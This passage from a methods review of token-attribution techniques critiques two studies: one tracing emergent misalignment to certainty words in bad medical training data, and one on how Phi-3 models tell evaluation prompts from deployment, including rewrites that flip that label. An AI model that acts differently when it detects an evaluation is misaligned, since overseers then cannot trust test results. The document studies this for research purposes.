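IG may have done poorly partly because these tests used so few steps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used 5, Huang and Chan used 16, and Liu and colleagues used 20, while Wang and Atanasova needed 500 to 1,000. On BERT, extra steps barely improved precision or comprehensiveness, but nobody seems to have checked whether that holds for larger models. *ICE* left IG out for models of 7 billion parameters or more because IG needed too much memory. The largest model in these tests, Llama 3.1 70B, is far behind the leading models of 2026.

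### What a list of single tokens leaves out

Suppose a classifier predicts how many stars a restaurant review gives, and the target is its logit for three stars. It has learned that the phrase "not bad" suggests three stars, but neither word does so alone. A second classifier adds one point for each word separately:

| Words present | Neither | "not" | "bad" | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
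| First classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the first target is $2ab$ and the second is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the words are present, IG with a zero baseline gives each word a score of 1 in both cases. So do Shapley values. The lists are identical and both name the right words, but deleting "not" takes the first target to 0 and the second only to 1. Four runs of the model are enough to measure the difference:

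$$I = F(\text{both}) - F(\text{not}) - F(\text{bad}) + F(\text{neither})$$

This interaction is 2 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. It is −2 for redundant words, such as "dreadful" and "awful" when either word alone adds 2 points and both together also add 2. An analyst can check one suspicious pair this way, but a text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs, and some effects need three or more words. In one of Huang and Chan's examples, a negative review contains the phrase "very little positive", and several explainers pick out "positive" alone. Even a list with all three words doesn't show that "little" reverses the meaning of "positive".

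The list also omits word order, which matters for Bastings and colleagues' ordered pairs. On short film reviews, the gradient norm had a precision of 1.00 for these pairs, but removing the two tokens would confirm only that they matter. An analyst could find the rule by swapping the tokens and rerunning the model, but would first have to suspect that order matters.

A list also does not describe the computation between input and output. If a model completes "17 + 25 =" correctly, a faithful list contains both numbers, whether the model added them or remembered the answer. Some high scores come from how models process text rather than what a token means. Liu and colleagues attribute the high influence of early tokens in one example to attention sinks, positions near the start of a text that receive a lot of attention regardless of content.

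The gap is wider when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many current models do. In the in-context learning tests, every attribution method did worse once the prompt included a reasoning chain, and one method assigned the chain over 80% of the total score. That score can accurately describe the final step, since the model may take its answer from the chain. But it shows little about which of the original examples led the model to write that chain. Finding out would require a separate attribution for the chain's tokens.

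## Using top-k lists as evidence: cases and a procedure

Two studies from September 2026 use high-scoring tokens as evidence about safety problems in language models. Both pool scores over many texts and then test the result with an intervention. Each intervention changes far more text than the words the conclusion is about, so it is weak evidence about those words.

### Training tokens and emergent misalignment

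A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, can start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) tried to find out which tokens in the training answers cause it.

They started with Llama 3.1 8B and a published update to its weights, which came from training on fluent but incorrect answers to medical questions. Their score for a token is the amount by which the update raises its log-probability:

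$$s_i = \log p_{\text{updated}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. The score needs no baseline, integration steps or explainer seed. It measures how much more likely the updated model is to write a token, whereas an IG score measures how much a token contributed to an output.

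Among 409,330 answer tokens, the top 1% held 9.6% of the total positive score, the top 5% held 32.4%, and the top 10% held 50.5%. Many of the highest-ranked tokens expressed certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". Masud and Parvez compiled a list of such words, which made up 5.3% of the answers but 12.9% of the score within the top 1% of tokens. Medical terms made up 2.9% of the answers and only 0.44% of that score. (The list of certainty words is broad. It includes "not", "can", "all" and "good".)

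Rare words could produce the same pattern, because a token that already has a high probability can't gain much. The scores had a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal, a token's negative log-probability under the original model. Masud and Parvez therefore divided the tokens into five groups by surprisal and checked each group separately. In Llama, certainty words were over-represented among the top tokens in every group, by a median factor of 1.86. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the median was only 1.10, so rarity explains most of the pattern there.

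They then trained smaller models on the same answers, but left the top-scoring 40% of tokens out of the training loss. The model still read these tokens but did not learn to produce them. The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful answers to eight non-medical questions, asked 100 times each and judged by GPT-4o:

| Tokens left out of the loss | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
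| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The effect is large, and the random mask shows that it doesn't come from the number of masked tokens. But certainty words are only 5.3% of all tokens, so they can make up at most 13% of the masked ones, and the experiment therefore can't show that confident wording causes emergent misalignment.

The top-scoring mask also removes the tokens that the model found hardest to predict, which may be most of what it had to learn. With this mask, the Llama model scored 93.5 for alignment and 87.4 for coherence, close to its scores of 95.2 and 87.9 before any fine-tuning. This may be because it learned little from the bad advice. Masud and Parvez reply that the mask mainly affected the words it targeted. Compared with the random mask, it raised perplexity (how badly the model predicts a text) by a factor of 3.7 on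 certainty words and 1.3 on medical terms. This is some evidence that the model learned the medical content, but they don't give its perplexity before training, so it's unclear how much it learned.

The ranking alone therefore supports the claim that the update raised the probability of certainty words more than their frequency would suggest, and in Llama more than their rarity would suggest. The masking supports the claim that the top-scoring 40% of tokens contain something these small models need to become misaligned. A better test of confident wording would compare masking only the certainty words with masking equally surprising words. Masud and Parvez plan to try a random mask matched on surprisal. They trained only one model per condition.

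Ranking the tokens by surprisal alone would be another useful comparison. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) scored whole training examples instead of tokens and checked the scores by retraining on filtered data. Its attribution scores identified examples that mattered, but so did a harmfulness score that didn't use the model's internals. If surprisal did as well as *TAME*'s score, the extra calculation would add little.

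### Tokens that suggest an evaluation

Singh and Chaudhary used IG to study how two Phi-3 models recognize evaluation prompts, setting the scores of the surrounding instructions to zero. The top 5% of the remaining tokens held about 70% of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. They infer that the smaller model matches surface patterns, such as the brackets around multiple-choice options, while the larger one uses the context of the whole prompt.

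They report results for only one baseline (zero) and one number of steps (50). Wang and Atanasova needed at least 500 steps for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Makino and colleagues found that the error from too few steps can be concentrated in a few words. Part of the difference between 70% and 45% could therefore be numerical error. Repeating the analysis with 500 steps and four baselines would take 40 times as many gradient evaluations, but using a random sample of 30 of the 300 prompts would reduce that to four times as many.

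Even if the percentages are accurate, concentrated attribution doesn't distinguish pattern-matching from understanding. A model that understood "This is a test" might rely almost entirely on "test". The prompts also limit the conclusion. A language model wrote them around two cues, artificial names and exam-like formatting, so it's not surprising that formatting scored high. The models' written reasoning gives the inference some separate support, because it relied on one of these cues in 90% of cases for Phi-3 Mini and 60% for Phi-3 Medium. However, Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that it may not reflect what a model computes.

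In the follow-up, another language model, given phrases that IG had associated with "Deployment", rewrote 200 prompts that the models had confidently labelled as evaluations. Phi-3 Mini then changed its label for 59.5% of the prompts and Phi-3 Medium for 48.0%.

This shows that the wording of a prompt affects the label, but not that the listed tokens do. The editor was also told to replace artificial names, remove phrases like "Evaluate the following" and make each prompt sound like a real request, so it would probably have changed many labels without IG. The rewriting also changed 39% to 56% of the labels given by Gemma and Llama models, to which Singh and Chaudhary had not applied IG. "Deployment" is arguably the right label for a prompt that now reads like a message from a colleague. Giving the same editor the same instructions, but with randomly chosen phrases in place of the IG list,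 would show what the list adds.

Singh and Chaudhary also altered the models' internal state directly, without using the token list. This raised the average rate of changed labels across six models from 48% to 71%.

### Pooling scores over texts

A pooled list depends on one more choice, which is how to combine a word's scores from different texts. Suppose these are the absolute scores of three words in a collection of reviews:

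| Word | Occurrences | Average score | Sum of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 400 | 0.02 | 8.0 |
| dreadful | 6 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| mouths | 1 | 1.50 | 1.5 |

Ranking tokens by summed score puts "the" first, because its 400 tiny scores add up. Ranking by average score puts "mouths" first, based on a single occurrence. Requiring at least three occurrences removes "mouths" and leaves "dreadful" at the top of the averaged list.

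Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, show on real data how much a top-k list can depend on the rule used to rank the words. They used Anchor, a method that keeps one word fixed, randomly replaces others, and calls the word an anchor if the prediction nearly always stays the same. For a classifier that separates spam from genuine toy reviews, they counted how often each word was an anchor for "genuine". The top ten by a rule based on the total count included "the", "to", "this" and "was", while the top ten by the share of a word's occurrences that were anchors included "mouths", "files" and "tipping". The two lists had no words in common, although they came from the same model, texts and anchors.

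Their solution assumes that some anchors are mistakes. With their settings, it ranks each word by

$$2 \times (\text{its share of all anchors}) - (\text{its share of all non-anchors})$$

A word like "the" scores lower because it is so often not an anchor, and a word that appears only once scores low because it makes up a tiny share of the anchors. The new list included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", but also "it" and "would". When Mor and colleagues deleted the top words from the reviews, the new list did about as well as the one based on total counts. The deletion test therefore didn't show which list was more useful, and they preferred the new one based partly on reading the words.

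*TopEx* makes the choice between summing and averaging explicit by multiplying each word's total score by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the sum, and a weight of 1 divided by the number of occurrences gives the average. Singh and Chaudhary don't say which they used. If they averaged, their minimum of three occurrences is low, because the average of three noisy scores still has 58% of the noise of one, and with thousands of words to choose from, some will reach the top by luck.

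Text length matters too. Summing the scores gives long texts more influence because they contribute more tokens. Dividing each text's scores by their total gives every text the same weight, but then the average token scores 0.1 in a 10-token text and 0.003 in a 300-token text, so averaging favours words from short texts. Counting how often a word makes the top five lets each text contribute five words, whatever its length.

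*TAME* ranks tokens from all answers together, so a few answers that the update made much more likely could supply many of the top tokens. Masud and Parvez checked for this by subtracting each answer's average score from its tokens' scores. In Llama, the median over-representation of certainty words fell from 1.86 to 1.49, so differences between answers explain only part of the pattern.

### A procedure for one text

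For a single text, the following steps separate tokens that are on the list under most reasonable settings from those that owe their place to one setting:

1. Choose the target, k, and the rules for merging and dropping tokens before looking at any scores. Otherwise it's easy to end the list just before an awkward token.
2. Raise the number of steps until the list settles, by the doubling rule given earlier. For a sampled explainer, raise the number of samples.
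3. Repeat the explanation with several baselines and, if the explainer is random, several seeds.
4. Count how many runs list each token, and record its sign.
5. Compare the counts with chance.
6. Mask the recurring tokens together, and compare the effect with that of masking similar tokens.
7. Report all the settings, including any that gave a different list.

The baselines in step 3 should be of different kinds. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports results for twelve baselines on an image network. On one measure, the results ranged from 0.549 to 0.618 across all twelve, but only from 0.587 to 0.591 across the five of uniform colour. Using only those five would have made the result look more robust than it was.

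Suppose an analyst explains why a model called a 40-token complaint "negative", using sampled Shapley values and k = 5. She represents missing tokens in four ways and uses five seeds for each, which makes 20 runs. These are invented counts of how often each token made the top five:

| Token | Deleted | Padding | Mask token | Ordinary word | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dreadful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
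| refund | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| never | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| but | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| waited | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 35 others | 3 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 23 |

The totals for "but" and "waited" are similar but have different causes. Whether "but" makes the list depends on how the analyst represents a missing token, so more samples won't settle it. "Waited" enters and leaves the list as the seed changes under all four methods, which suggests that its score is close to the cutoff. More samples would probably settle whether it belongs on the list, unless it is tied with another token.

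With IG instead of sampled Shapley values, the 20 runs would be only four different runs, each counted five times.

Five seeds may also be too few. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability estimates for LIME and SHAP generally changed little with the number of runs, but that on one dataset, five runs made the features look easier to tell apart than they were.

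If each run picked five of the 40 tokens at random, a token would make the list 2.5 times in 20 runs on average, and the chance of nine or more would be about 0.03%. Even "waited" easily passes this test, but the test is too weak, because an explainer that always listed the five longest words would give each of them a count of 20. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods differ in which words and positions they tend to rank first in artificial sentences. Running the same 20 settings on a copy of the model with random weights would show which tokens the explainer ranks highly regardless of what the model has learned.

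Step 6 addresses the same problem by testing the model directly. Suppose nine unlisted words resemble "dreadful", "refund" and "never" in position, word class and surprisal. They form 84 groups of three, few enough to mask each in turn. If masking the three listed words lowers the target by 3.1 and masking any other group lowers it by no more than 1.2, the model depends on the listed words more than on similar ones. Masked text may be unlike anything in training, but that applies to the listed words and the other 84 groups alike.

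A useful report of this result would say that "dreadful" and "refund" appeared in the top five in all 20 runs, "never" appeared in 17, and "but" appeared mainly when missing tokens were deleted or padded. It would also give the exact model version, the target, the number of samples and the results of the masking test.

### Why a count is not a probability

The count of 11 out of 20 for "but" depends on the four ways of representing a missing token, which the analyst chose rather than sampled at random. If she had used only deletion and padding, "but" would have made the list in 10 of 10 runs, and with only the mask token and the ordinary word, in 1 of 10. The count therefore doesn't mean there is a 55% chance that the model relied on "but".

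When only the seed varies, the share of runs that list a token estimates the chance that the explainer will list it in another run with the same settings. As the explainer draws more samples per run, this chance approaches 0 or 1 for every token that isn't tied at the top-k cutoff, whether or not the model relied on the token.

Statisticians have studied a similar count. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, apply a method for choosing variables to many random halves of a dataset and keep the variables it chooses most often. If the method chooses $q$ of $p$ variables on average, and they keep those chosen in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs, where $\pi$ is above one half, the expected number of irrelevant variables they keep is at most

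$$\frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

For $q = 5$, $p = 40$ and $\pi = 0.85$, this is 0.89, but it doesn't follow that fewer than one of the three recurring tokens is expected to be irrelevant. The formula assumes that each run uses a random half of a dataset, and the 20 runs all explain the same text. It also assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and treats all irrelevant variables alike. An explainer that favours certain words and positions doesn't treat them alike.

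Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove both assumptions about the method, but get a weaker guarantee as a result. It limits how many variables with a low chance of selection end up in the final set, but doesn't establish whether a variable is relevant. They argue that one can't hope for more, because repeating a method only shows which variables it tends to choose.

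### Averaging the runs

Instead of counting, the analyst could average each token's scores over the 20 runs and print one list. This keeps the sizes of the scores, so a token that just misses the cut in every run doesn't look unimportant. Averaging also reduces sampling noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of independent runs, which is about 4.5 for 20 runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) confirmed this rate for scores that measure how much an image classifier relies on a concept.

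Averaging over seeds is well justified because every seed estimates the same scores. But different baselines give different exact scores, and averaging these can hide the most important feature. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour by comparing it with many other hours in the data. The time of day had an average score of 3, against 47 for temperature. Yet in over 60% of the individual comparisons, the time of day had the largest absolute score. Its scores were positive in some comparisons and negative in others, presumably because 210 is high for the night and low for rush hour, so they nearly cancelled out.

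Merrick and Taly suggest first choosing which inputs to use as references, for example by comparing a rejected loan application only with accepted ones. If the scores still vary widely, they group references that produce similar scores and report the average for each group. In a model of people's incomes, capital gains had an average score of −0.70 for one group, which contained 4.4% of the references, and −0.03 over all references.

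A single average can be defended because it measures how this input differs from a typical reference. For text, that is reasonable when the references are real reviews. An average over deletion, padding and mask tokens has no such meaning, because there is no reason to compare a review with a mixture of the three.

Averaging over separately trained models can also hide a legitimate disagreement. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five small networks on artificial data in which two of the four features were equally important. Four networks, and the average of all five, ranked the second of these features above the first. The fifth reversed that order, although it had the second-lowest error. Laberge and colleagues therefore keep only the comparisons on which all good models agree. In this example, that places both features above the other two but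 leaves their order relative to each other undecided.

Their rule also works for the 20 runs on one model. "Dreadful" and "refund" would each rank above another token only if they scored higher than it in every run. However, one bad run can remove a correct comparison, and adding runs can only remove more comparisons. The rule is therefore best applied with enough steps or samples that numerical error no longer changes the order.
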